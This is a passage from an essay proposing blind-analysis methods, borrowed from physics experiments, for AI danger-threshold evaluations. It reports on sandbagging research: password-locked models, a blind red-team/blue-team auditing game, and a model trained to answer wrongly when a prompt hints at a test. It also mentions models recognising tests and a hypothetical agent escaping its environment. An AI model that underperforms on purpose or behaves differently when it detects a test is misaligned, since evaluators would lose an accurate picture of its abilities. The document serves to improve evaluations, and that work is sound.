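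The threshold would be harder to keep secret than the muon frequencies were. Evaluators may remember the last model's threshold, or guess that the new one is a round number such as 50 or 80 per cent. Developers also publish some thresholds in advance so that outsiders can hold them to their commitments. When a threshold is public, evaluators would have to hide the model's score from the measuring group instead.

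The division also would not make the measuring group indifferent to the result. Its members would still know that a lower score puts the launch at less risk, and evaluators using a score server would know the same about a smaller gain. At Brookhaven, by contrast, a team that pushed its frequency up or down could not tell whether this would make the final answer look better.

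## Deciding who may see what

A held-out set or a score server does little good if the people making the choices can get the hidden information some other way. In a physics experiment, the same information is usually hidden from everyone on the team, because none of them may know the result. The parties to an AI evaluation have different jobs, so different information would need to be hidden from each. The table is a proposal, although evaluators already follow parts of it.

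| Party | What it needs to see | What it should not know |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation team | The tuning tasks, why attempts fail, how much each change helps | The true score, and the tasks in the evaluation set |
| Graders | The answers and the marking scheme | Which model or set-up produced an answer, and the running total |
| Custodian | The hidden offset or the evaluation tasks | Which choices the team is weighing and, if possible, the scores |
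| Developer | Enough about the tests to supply a working model | The evaluation tasks, and any score before unblinding |
| Decision-makers | The final score, its uncertainty and the choices behind it | Any score before unblinding |
| The model | The task and the tools | The answers, and the fact that this is a test |

The rule for decision-makers may be the hardest to enforce, because they are usually the developer's own executives, have a launch to plan, and may employ most of the other people listed in the table.

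The last row has no counterpart in physics, since a model is more like a patient in a drug trial than like a particle. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, and that it may recognize a test without mentioning it. The clue can be as small as a file path. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a test of whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages displayed a file path that revealed the test to the model, and researchers discovered this only later.

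### The outsider who knew the mass

The Irvine gravity experiment of 1985, in which an outsider kept the exact mass of a test weight, is a good model for the custodian's job. The physicists used a torsion balance, a suspended bar that twists when something pulls on it. They placed a pair of 7.3-kilogram masses 105 centimetres from the balance and the 43-gram test weight 5 centimetres from it. They had chosen the masses and distances so that Newton's law predicted almost no change in the twist when all three objects were moved to opposing positions. A clear change would have meant that gravity does not weaken with the square of the distance.

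The pull of the small weight is proportional to its mass, which the group knew only to one per cent. The physicists could therefore select data and correct for errors without knowing whether their results agreed with Newton's law. Klein and Roodman write that the group used the exact mass only when it was ready to report its first results. The group later improved the analysis and published both the blind measurement and the improved one.

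The outsider needed to know only one number, and didn't need to know anything about the twist of the balance. A custodian who knows so little can't give hints. Klein and Roodman open their review with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by pawing the ground. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer find the answer. People who knew the sum had been showing him when to stop without realising it. A custodian who sees the true scores and meets the elicitation team every week could also give cues unintentionally, perhaps just by asking whether they are sure they have finished.

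Evaluators could reduce this risk by splitting the job between a person and a program. The person, who should not report to anyone responsible for the launch, draws the hidden offset and keeps a sealed copy but never sees a score. The program adds the offset without displaying the true result to anyone. This arrangement is harder to maintain than Irvine's because the program can break down, and whoever repairs it may well see true scores. That engineer would then have to stay out of the elicitation team's discussions until unblinding.

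### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Outside evaluators have a different secrecy problem. If they send their questions to a developer's system, the questions may leak into the training of later models. If they run the model themselves, the developer has to hand over its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods protected evaluators' privacy particularly poorly.

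In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way round it. As Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain, its partners were the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the non-profit evaluator AVERI, the benchmark maker MLCommons, and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for computing on other people's private data. Both sides placed their secrets in a secure enclave. This is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

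1. One party starts the enclave. Its only special privilege is that it can switch the enclave off.
2. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of all the software that is running. Each party checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects.
3. The parties upload the model, the questions and their code. Each reviews the other's code. A party can black out secret passages, provided that these call only approved functions that can't send data out.
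4. Once both parties approve, the enclave runs the code and releases the result to one or both of them, as they have agreed.

AVERI and the Singapore institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI used prompts from the reserve of AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark. These prompts covered subjects from biological weapons to self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore institute then ran its own private prompts on content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

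Trask and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the guarantee. An enclave protects its contents as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude, but here Google owned both the cloud and the model. Google's services also signed and verified the fingerprint. Rewriting the Gemini software to use only openly published components would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. Someone who distrusts Google would still have to rely on its word for a good deal. Even so, the pilot went much further than its 2024 forerunner, in which Anthropic and the UK's institute tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a public data set.

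The pilot was not a blind analysis in the physicists' sense, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses and could see how the model was doing while they still had judgements to make. The enclave would not have stopped them from reinterpreting a criterion or dropping an awkward prompt. There is no sign that they did, and MLCommons working groups had already produced the criteria. But the secrecy only kept the questions from Google and the weights from the evaluators, and did not prevent either party from influencing the result.

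Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. A developer could do the same with an enclave that hid the questions, as long as it received its scores.

Evaluators could adapt the technology, because an enclave runs only the code that both parties have approved. That code could be a score server that adds a hidden offset, or a program that releases the evaluation-set score once and then refuses further runs. No human custodian would need to know the secret. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required, but most of the effort in the pilot went into legal agreements and code review, and evaluators would have to repeat the review whenever they changed the scoring program.

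### Sequestered tests at NIST

A US government programme, NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, protects test data in a more traditional way, by entrusting both the data and the models to a neutral body. NIST scheduled the first evaluation period to begin in August 2026. Organisations submit a private data set with a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the data. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret. NIST itself can see both the data and the models, which nobody could do in an ideal enclave.

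NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests, none of which measures a dangerous ability. The first has 641 trials in which models read images used to control quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. The second has 10,000 trials on images of human genetic variants, and the third has 3,000 on recognising public safety events.

NIST's testing is closer to blind analysis than the enclave pilot is in one respect. NIST has a test plan and a metric for each task, so a developer can't choose the scoring after seeing how its model did. But NIST has much less to decide than a team testing for a danger threshold, because it measures the systems developers submit and does no elicitation.

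NIST posts the results of all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them, which makes it harder to hide a bad score. But a developer that submitted one version after another could learn from each posted result, as with any held-out set that evaluators use repeatedly. The programme is also voluntary, so a developer can keep a model out of it.

### The trouble with transcripts

The most serious obstacle to blinding an AI evaluation is that evaluators have to read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. Klein and Roodman warn that their techniques, and perhaps all blind techniques, fail when people inspect events one by one to reject background or identify signals. Physicists can choose an energy cut in advance and apply it to every event, but they have to look at an odd event to judge it, and by then they know whether keeping it would help their result.

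A transcript usually shows whether the model succeeded. In a hacking test, for example, the model has to find a hidden string of text called a flag, and anyone reading the transcript can see whether it did. Adding a hidden offset to the score therefore doesn't blind someone who reads every transcript.

Evaluators still need to read transcripts, because the score alone may be badly wrong. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 6,390 transcripts in which one model had used the answer-submission tool to decline about 30 per cent of its tasks. A program that marked these as ordinary failures would have made the model look much less able than it might be. Scores can also be too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with a customer-service benchmark had real test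 questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this from the agent's logs after the evaluation and removed the agent from their analysis.

But the decision to read transcripts can depend on the score. Dubois and colleagues, whose guide draws on staff of the UK and US government institutes and METR, illustrate their method with 40 hacking challenges that a model attempted ten times each. They looked at some of the transcripts because the scores were unexpectedly low, and found that the agent had sometimes refused steps it called "too dangerous". The refusals were real, but they would not have searched for them if the scores had matched expectations, and Barlow describes a similar routine in physics.

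The guide's advice on sampling has a similar weakness. It suggests looking at passes and failures, extreme scores, and attempts that only just passed or failed. These are good places to find faults, but they are also where a judgement about one attempt is most likely to change the result, so no one person should choose the transcripts, judge them and know the threshold.

### Reading without learning the score

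The simplest remedy is to read only transcripts from the tuning set. Evaluators can then find broken tools and common refusals while the evaluation set stays unread. But each task can have its own faults, and reading the tuning transcripts won't reveal those in the evaluation set. If 4 per cent of tasks are broken, an evaluation set of 50 tasks has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one broken task. The rule also doesn't hide the tuning score, from which evaluators may already be able to infer the verdict.

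A custodian could deal with the second problem by choosing which transcripts the elicitation team reads. Suppose a model has passed 51 of 100 tuning tasks. The custodian hands over ten passes and ten failures, as they would for a score of 30 or 70. The readers find that two of the passes involved cheating and three of the failures came from a broken tool. They now know what to repair, but they can't infer the score from the even split. The custodian, who knows the totals, can estimate that about ten of the passes and 15 of the failures are suspect. These estimates are rough because each is based on only ten transcripts, and the method fails when a model passes almost everything or almost nothing.

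For the final run, evaluators could give the transcripts to readers who took no part in elicitation. These readers would apply written rules on what counts as a broken task or as cheating, and send their findings to the custodian without comparing notes. If five readers each take ten of 50 transcripts, each can estimate the overall score only to within about 31 points.

Dividing the work hides the total but not the outcome of each attempt, so a reader who hopes for a low score could still be stricter with successes. Showing readers only short extracts might help. Dubois and colleagues point out that about five turns before and after a moment of interest can be more useful than a whole transcript. They suggest this to save time, but it could also hide the outcome. A reader shown only the exchanges around an error message could often judge whether the tool was at fault without learning whether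 the model went on to solve the task. Cheating is harder to judge this way, since the reader may need to see how the model reached its answer.

### Automated scanners

A scanner is a program, often built on a language model, that searches transcripts for a particular pattern. Evaluators increasingly need scanners even without blinding. Mohl and colleagues note that a single task can now use between 100 million and a billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, and nobody can read that much. A scanner could also help keep evaluators blind to results, for example by reporting that 12 transcripts contain tool failures without revealing how many attempts succeeded.

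Simple scanners are unreliable. In the hacking example, Dubois and colleagues first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This search found some refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many ways.

Mohl and colleagues built more capable scanners for four faults: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that a model can pass by guessing, and unclear instructions about answer format. They refined the scanners on one group of transcripts, then froze the scanners and tested them on another. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that a random manual check would probably have missed. They also missed some faults, and their accuracy varied with the benchmark, the type of fault and the model that did the scanning.

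Human reviewers judged the 742 test transcripts to set the standard for assessing the scanners, but they could see the scanners' output, which may have influenced their judgements. Before scanners are used in a blind evaluation, people should label a sample without seeing that output.

The number of transcripts also matters. Suppose a fault affects a share v of all transcripts and a reviewer catches a share s of the cases. The chance of finding none in n independent transcripts is

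(1 − s × v)ⁿ.

Mohl and colleagues give the minimum number of transcripts that evaluators need to check, without finding a case, to rule out with 95 per cent confidence that a fault affects 5 per cent of transcripts. The minimum is about 75 if people catch 80 per cent of cases, or about 120 if a scanner catches half. If the same scanner finds no cases in only 50 transcripts from a final run, evaluators can rule out only faults that affect more than about 12 per cent of transcripts.

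Freezing a scanner before the final run turns many judgements into one rule, which is what Klein and Roodman's techniques require. The bias can return when people check the flagged attempts. If the scanner flags 12 attempts and an evaluator overrules it on the four that would change the verdict, freezing it has achieved little. Evaluators could instead have someone who doesn't know the score check all the flagged attempts and a random sample of the others.

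### Hiding the model from the graders

When people grade the answers, the custodian can hide which model wrote them. Blind grading is already common in less demanding settings. For example, VentureBeat reported that Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, compared AI models through blind testing with a representative sample of people.

In a threshold evaluation, the comparison could include people as well as models. In the test where experts write protocols for reconstructing a virus, the custodian could mix protocols written with the new model, with an older model and with no model. Graders who expect the new model to be dangerous could then mark its protocols more generously only if they recognised its style. Removing headings and standard phrases would make the style harder to recognise, but heavy editing might also remove or introduce mistakes.

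Mixing answers from different models also hides the new model's score from a grader who counts passes, as long as the grader does not know the proportions. Suppose 60 of 100 answers come from the new model and 40 from an older one, and the grader passes 45. A grader who knew those numbers, and that the older model usually passes 36 per cent of the time, could estimate that the new model had passed 51 per cent.

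Hiding which model and set-up produced an answer works for marking but much less well for finding faults, because someone investigating a broken tool often needs those details. Evaluators would therefore do better to have one group mark the answers and another repair the tools.

### When a dangerous result can't wait

One safety objection to blinding is that it can delay the discovery that a model is dangerous. Particle physicists rarely have to consider this, because a new particle does no harm if it stays hidden until the analysis is ready. Suppose an improvement to the tools takes a model over a danger threshold in the first week, and unblinding is due in the fifth. Nobody would know for a month, during which the developer's employees may be using the model and its weights may be protected by security meant for a less dangerous one.

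Clinical trials face a sharper form of this conflict, because patients may be dying from a treatment while their doctors do not know who is receiving it. Large trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, usually of doctors and at least one statistician, who take no part in running the trial. A separate statistician prepares reports comparing the treatment groups. The committee discusses these in closed sessions and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The investigators attend only the open sessions, which cover matters such as recruitment. If the committee recommends continuing, the investigators learn little beyond that recommendation.

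The committee looks at the results repeatedly, so it has to allow for luck. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5 per cent test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. Trials therefore set limits in advance, usually requiring much stronger evidence early on.

An equivalent committee for AI evaluations would need direct access to the true scores and the transcripts. Its members could not have any role in elicitation, scoring or the launch, and they would need enough expertise to recognise a broken test. They would also need a contact who can restrict the model's use or tighten its security without telling the elicitation team why. One difficulty with this proposal is that the elicitation team could also infer something about the scores from the committee's silence.

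Suppose the threshold is 50 and the committee has promised to stop the evaluation as soon as the true score reaches it. As long as the work continues, the team can infer that the model is still below 50, so the offset doesn't hide whether it has reached the threshold. If the committee steps in only at 65, the team learns much less from its silence, because a team that expects a score of about 50, with a standard deviation of 8 points, would already have put the chance of reaching 65 at only 3 per cent. But a model that scored between 50 and 65 would go unreported until unblinding.

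The developer could cover that gap by treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold until the evaluation ends. Employees would have restricted access for a few weeks, and the weights would get the stronger protection from the start. This would be a burden, especially for a company that wants to use the model in its own research, but it would remove most of the danger in waiting. A developer that refused would have a weak case for blinding a test of a model already in use.

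The committee could also send its warnings only to the security staff while the evaluators carried on as before. The evaluators could then infer nothing from the committee's silence, provided they did not notice any new restrictions.

Anyone who notices an event such as an agent breaking out of its test environment should immediately tell those who can help, even if the report reveals something about the model's ability. Drug trials allow a similar exception when a doctor can't treat an emergency without knowing what the patient has been taking. Learning about one patient reveals little about the whole trial, just as reporting one escape need not reveal the model's final score.

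Trial sponsors usually appoint the monitoring committee, and its recommendations are generally advisory. An AI developer that copied this arrangement could ignore a warning that only a few people had seen. To make that harder, the committee could log each warning with its date and send a sealed copy to an outside body, which would publish the log after unblinding.

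## Rehearsing with planted signals

Hiding a result from a team also hides signs that its method would miss a real effect. For example, if an elicitation team overlooked a tool the model needed, the scores would be too low, and a hidden offset would make that harder to notice. Physicists guard against this by planting false signals in their data and checking whether the analysts find them. Evaluators could similarly test whether a team finds an ability that was deliberately hidden in a model.

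### LIGO's blind injection

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time, and in 2010 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO, with two detectors in the United States, and Virgo, with one in Italy, were looking for waves from black holes or neutron stars that spiral together and merge. The detectors often produced blips themselves, so the physicists had to distinguish these from real waves.

In 2009 the two collaborations agreed to let a few of their members fake a signal. Two LIGO physicists, Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, write in Nautilus that about five people knew the secret and that many senior managers did not. The team could plant one signal, several or none. It left a record in data channels that everyone else had promised not to open, and the answer went into a sealed envelope. The analysts knew only that any signal they found might be planted.

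On 16 September 2010 both LIGO detectors recorded a strong "chirp", the rising tone a merger should produce. Nine physicists discussed it by phone for about half an hour, then had robotic telescopes photograph the part of the sky it seemed to come from. The images showed nothing unusual.

The analysts then had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a match between two detectors. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how they did this. They shifted one detector's data in time, so that a real wave would no longer line up across the two detectors, and counted the accidental matches. After a hundred shifts, they could say only that noise would produce such a match less than once in 23 years. With many more shifts, equivalent to 200,000 years of observation, they found five matches at least as strong,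 or one in 40,000 years. Because the event could have appeared in any of six categories, they adjusted the estimate to one false alarm in about 7,000 years.

All five matches paired the candidate's own signal in one detector with noise in the other. Leaving them out would have made the event look even rarer, but the team kept them in. Analysts who want a discovery could easily get such a choice wrong, and the team had to make it while believing the discovery might be real.

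A second search, for short bursts of any shape, did not count the event as a detection. According to Hayama (2011), a false alarm that strong would occur about once in 3.3 years, too often to meet the search's threshold of once in eight years.

The physicists spent six months on the analysis and wrote a discovery paper. Hundreds of them argued over its title and settled on claiming "evidence" for a direct detection. On 14 March 2011 more than 300 people met in Arcadia, California, with another hundred online. An independent committee had checked the work, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. Jay Marx, the director of the LIGO Laboratory, then opened the envelope and revealed that the secret team had faked the wave by nudging the detectors' mirrors.

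The analysts had found the signal, but their description of its source didn't match what the secret team had intended. They thought it came from two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, while the secret team had meant to imitate a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. Within hours, LIGO traced the discrepancy to the secret team's software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. The analysts recovered the right values once they allowed for these mistakes. They then removed the event from the data and published the search with no detections.

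Kanner and Weinstein think the possibility of a fake made everyone more open-minded. Colleagues who doubted the detectors were sensitive enough had to consider that they might be wrong, and those eager for a discovery had to be careful. The collaborations also agreed for the first time on how much evidence a detection required. When a real wave arrived in September 2015, they reused the checklist from 2010. But first they checked that nobody had planted this one, by opening the secret channel and searching dozens of others for signs of a forgery by a disgruntled colleague.

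The exercise tested the procedure well but gave little information about how often the search would succeed. One success in one trial is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any detection rate above 2.5 per cent. The planted signal was also somewhat stronger than the weakest signal physicists would normally consider a candidate. To measure the search's sensitivity, the team added many simulated signals to the recorded data and counted how many it recovered at each distance. Because the analysts knew about these signals, this measurement tested only the software.

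### Salting in dark-matter searches

Some physicists plant many small signals instead of one dramatic one, a practice called salting. *Recommended conventions for reporting results from direct dark matter searches* (2021) defines it as injecting fake signal events without telling the analysts which events are fake, how many there are or how they are distributed. The neutrons added in the Sudbury experiment hid a total, but salting also makes it risky for analysts to look for an excuse to discard an inconvenient event, because the event may be fake and its loss would show at unblinding.

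LUX was an underground search for dark matter particles, which would produce two pulses of light when they hit xenon nuclei. Its scientists needed to see all their data, so they mixed fake events in with the real ones, a method called salting. *Sub-GeV Dark Matter Searches and Electric Field Studies* (2019) explains that LUX made about 100 fake events by combining pulses from calibration data it had set aside. One person kept the list of fakes secret until the analysis was complete, then revealed which of the surviving events were fake. Salting didn't catch every problem, and *Results from a search for dark matter in the complete LUX exposure* (2016) reports that the team still had to add two cuts after unblinding.

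The number of fake events has to be large enough to confuse the analysts but small enough that they can still study the real data. In CDMSlite, another dark-matter search, the team aimed for a false signal between one and three times as large as the limit it expected to set. According to *Search for Low-Mass Dark Matter with CDMSlite Using a Profile Likelihood Fit* (2018), this meant choosing a secret number between 280 and 840. The number turned out to be 393, of which 105 remained in the signal region after cuts. The team replaced real events with the fakes because its data format numbered events in sequence. It changed only the recorded pulses and kept details such as the time stamps.

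LZ, the successor to LUX, planted far fewer fake events. Eriksen (2025) reports that it planted eight in a run of 220 days between March 2023 and April 2024, and that seven passed all the cuts. Removing those seven left 1,220 events. Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues (2024), in *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure*, found no excess over the expected background in these and earlier data.

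Losing one of eight fake events was consistent with the efficiency LZ expected. But keeping seven of eight gives a 95 per cent interval of 47 to almost 100 per cent for the efficiency, so the salt alone would have been a very rough check. LZ measured its efficiency on much larger calibration samples and used the salt mainly to keep analysts from knowing which events were real.

Eight events can do that because a few events matter so much in these searches. LZ (2026) reported in September a single unusual event with a significance of 2.6 sigma, after allowing for the many places where one might have appeared. In a recent search for solar neutrinos, LZ matched the number of fake events, or salt, to the uncertainty in the number of real events it expected. Uson (2026) gives a 97 per cent chance of between zero and four fakes, which implies an average of about 1.7. Analysts who saw two more events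 than they expected could not tell whether these were neutrinos or salt.

### Models with a planted ability

For AI evaluations, a custodian could give an elicitation team several models, some with a hidden ability and some without, without saying which is which. The custodian would know how well each model can perform and could compare that with the score the team reaches. This is a proposal, but researchers have already built suitable models and tried parts of the procedure.

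Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when a password appears in the prompt. Without it, the models imitate a much weaker model. In the coding test, a seven-billion-parameter model gave answers like those of a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. They used five kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions, explaining bugs, and a toy problem of applying simple functions in sequence.

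Further training on good answers worked best. For tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, and 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the subjects had different passwords.

Recovery was less reliable without good examples. Training on answers from a mediocre model left the locked model's score well below its true level, however many answers the researchers used. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's correct attempts, worked for code but did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a weak model that had little success to reward. The need for good examples is a problem for threshold evaluations, because a model may be able to do something dangerous that no available expert can demonstrate.

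This tested the methods, not a blind team, because the researchers knew every model had something to find. An elicitation team that knows this will keep trying until it succeeds, but a team testing a real model may stop because it thinks there is nothing left to find.

### A blind test with five models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a test run by researchers at UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models without telling a blue team which of them were hiding an ability. The blue team had to identify those models and the tests on which they hid it. It first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models.

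| Model | What the red team had done | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid its ability on many tests | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Hid its ability on hacking tasks only | Caught | Missed |
| Maple | Hid nothing, but made it switch languages | False alarm | Cleared |
| Baobab | Hid nothing, but made it overuse double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Yew | Padded a small model to look larger | False alarm | False alarm |

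The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar should be deployed. It had expected Yew to be more capable than a small model, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious.

Training on a single correct answer recovered Cedar's full ability. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later check showed it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the training probably taught it new skills as well as uncovering existing ones. Training also raised the scores of some models with no hidden abilities, which made them hard to distinguish from models that had them.

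In a threshold evaluation, the elicitation team has an easier job than the blue team had, because it needs to raise the score to the model's true level but doesn't have to explain why the score was low. To do this, Taylor and colleagues recommend training the model on the task being tested. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that has its own reasons for underperforming.

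### Newer ways of recovering hidden abilities

A study from August 2026 suggests that evaluators may not always need to retrain a model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. They then set the activity that differed most to the value it had when the model answered honestly. On eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, this recovered between 94 and 101 per cent of the hidden performance, about as much as training did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to identify which activity to change.

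Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer wrongly whenever its prompt suggested a test. The model got 85 per cent of questions right without such a hint and 4 per cent with one, and their method recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The method failed on models with a stronger lock, which were trained to scramble their internal activity whenever the password was missing.

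For the password-locked models, though, the honest examples came from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that evaluators who know the password don't need to elicit anything. The study instead gets honest examples by writing the start of the model's answer, which partly restores the ability. A blind rehearsal would need a method like this, because only the custodian would have the password.

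### What eight out of ten would mean

Suppose a custodian gives an elicitation team ten models with a planted ability, mixed with others that lack it, and the team recovers the ability in eight of the ten. The best estimate of the team's detection rate is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 44 to 97 per cent. A team with a true rate at the lower end would have only a 2.5 per cent chance of recovering eight or more, and a team at the upper end would have the same chance of recovering eight or fewer.

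Now suppose the same team tests a real model, and it scores below the threshold. The rehearsal doesn't mean that there is an 80 per cent chance that the model lacks the ability. That chance also depends on how likely the model was to have the ability in the first place. If that probability was q and the team's detection rate is d, the probability that the model has the ability after all is

P = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q),

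assuming that a model without the ability never reaches the threshold.

| Detection rate | If q was 20% | If q was 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 12% | 36% |
| 80% | 5% | 17% |
| 97% | 0.7% | 3% |

A low score is therefore reassuring in every case, but the degree of reassurance varies more than tenfold across the interval. Evaluators can't get q from the rehearsal either, so they would have to judge it from other evidence, such as the model's scores on related tasks.

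Testing more models would narrow the interval, but slowly. Eighty successes in a hundred would give an interval of 71 to 87 per cent. To show that its detection rate is at least 90 per cent, a team with no failures would need to test 36 models. These figures assume independent trials. Ten models that one person locked in the same way are closer to one trial than to ten. In the game run by Taylor and colleagues, both models with hidden abilities came from the same original model.

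The two failures may be more useful than the percentage, because the team can learn what it missed and correct its method before testing the real model. It would then need new planted models to measure the improvement. The custodian should tell whoever monitors the true scores about the rehearsal, so that a planted ability doesn't trigger a real emergency response.

### How a planted ability differs from a natural one

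The detection rate applies to a real AI model only if the planted abilities are about as hard to find as natural ones. LIGO's false wave only approximated a real one because it came from an outdated waveform model, but physicists could at least calculate what a merger should look like. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI model's undiscovered abilities behave.

Some planted abilities are probably too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted traits and found that the training left unusually strong traces inside them. Greenblatt and colleagues note that they trained their models to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the ability easier to bring out. When they built small models with the lock in place from the start, unlocking them took two to four times as much data.

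Other planted signals may be too hard to find, because a red team that sets out to fool evaluators can hide an ability better than ordinary training would by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the way researchers plant a trait strongly affects how easily others can find it. Le and colleagues found that a correction that worked for one way of hiding an ability did not work for another. Custodians should therefore use several planting methods and report the detection rate for each. They can also check for giveaways by testing whether the altered model's answers can be told apart from the original's, as *How to train your model organism* (2026) does.

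A password lock also represents only one reason for a low score. Greenblatt and colleagues designed theirs to test whether evaluators can find an ability that the right prompt would reveal, not how much a model would gain from better tools. To test whether the elicitation team notices problems with tools, a custodian could plant faults in them, for example by making a search tool cut off long results. This would be much cheaper than training new models, and the custodian could repair the tool to measure the true score.

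## Freezing the plan and deciding when to look

A team that works blind eventually has to look at its result. Blinding keeps analysts from ending their work just because the result looks right, but they can still lose patience and look before they have settled every choice. Large physics collaborations therefore often require analysts to write down their method, freeze it and get permission before looking.

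### How a collaboration gives permission

BABAR, the B-meson experiment at Stanford, often made unblinding part of its internal review. As Roodman describes it, analysts present their work, colleagues review it, and the analysts make any changes, all while the result is still hidden. Reviewers who don't know the result have to judge the work by its method. The analysts unblind once a wider analysis group or a review committee is satisfied. Klein and Roodman suggest that other collaborations also have someone other than the analysts decide when to unblind, and think this makes the review more effective.

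BABAR did not require every analysis to be blind. According to *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, it discovered a particle called the D_sJ*(2317) in an analysis that was not. BABAR kept collecting data after its first publications, and teams that updated a blind analysis often wanted to improve the method too. BABAR allowed this but no longer called the new result blind. AI evaluators who improve a procedure between one model and the next could adopt the same rule.

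*Methods for a blind analysis of isobar data* (Adam, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2019) sets out more detailed rules for STAR, an experiment at Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider. In 2018 STAR recorded collisions between ruthenium nuclei and, separately, between zirconium nuclei. Both kinds of nucleus contain 96 protons and neutrons in total, but ruthenium has four more protons, so its collisions produce a stronger magnetic field. The physicists wanted to know whether this field drives an electric current, a phenomenon known as the chiral magnetic effect. They expected the results for the two elements to differ by only about 3 per cent, so a small bias could have hidden the effect or produced a false sign of it.

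STAR gave its analysts the data in three steps:

1. Files that mixed collisions of both elements, for tuning the analysis code.
2. Files that each came from one run of about 30 minutes, with the element disguised. Analysts could now correct only for differences between runs.
3. The full data with nothing hidden, for a final pass with the frozen code.

In the first two steps, STAR left out a random share of the events so that nobody could identify the element by counting. Only two experts knew how the mixing worked, and neither could take part in the blind analyses.

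Before the second step, the analysts had to document their cuts, corrections and uncertainties, and state how they would decide on corrections to single runs. They updated these notes before the third step. Each time, they also gave their code to a "godparent committee", which had followed the work from early on. Once the committee was satisfied, the analysts presented the analysis to the heads of the physics working groups.

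STAR's management set a date for each step, based on the analysts' own estimates. It could postpone a date if the work needed more time, but could bring one forward only if every blind analysis was ready. Management also settled disagreements about whether to go ahead. After unblinding, a further review checked that the frozen code had produced the results.

The collaboration approved this procedure in January 2018, before it took the data, and rehearsed it on collisions of gold nuclei. It also required every paper on the 2018 data to state whether the analysis had followed the procedure.

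An AI developer could copy most of this. A committee from outside the elicitation team could review the written method and the code, check how much the latest changes had added, and approve unblinding without seeing the score. STAR's way of settling disputes would transfer less well because a developer's managers, unlike STAR's, usually have a product to launch. Someone else should settle disagreements between the committee and the evaluators.

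Lyons advises a collaboration with several groups analysing the same data to decide how it will present their results before it sees any numbers. The same applies to a developer with two elicitation teams. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams' true scores are 51 and 44. The model crosses the threshold if the developer reports the higher score, but not if it reports the average of 47.5. For a danger threshold, the higher score is usually the better choice because someone misusing the model needs only one method that works, but the developer should commit to that choice before seeing the scores.

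### Fixing the plan or hiding the result

Preregistration and blind analysis both stop researchers from choosing a method because they like its result. In preregistration, researchers commit to a dated plan before they have any data. Blind analysis hides how each choice affects the answer, so researchers can still adapt their method to the real data.

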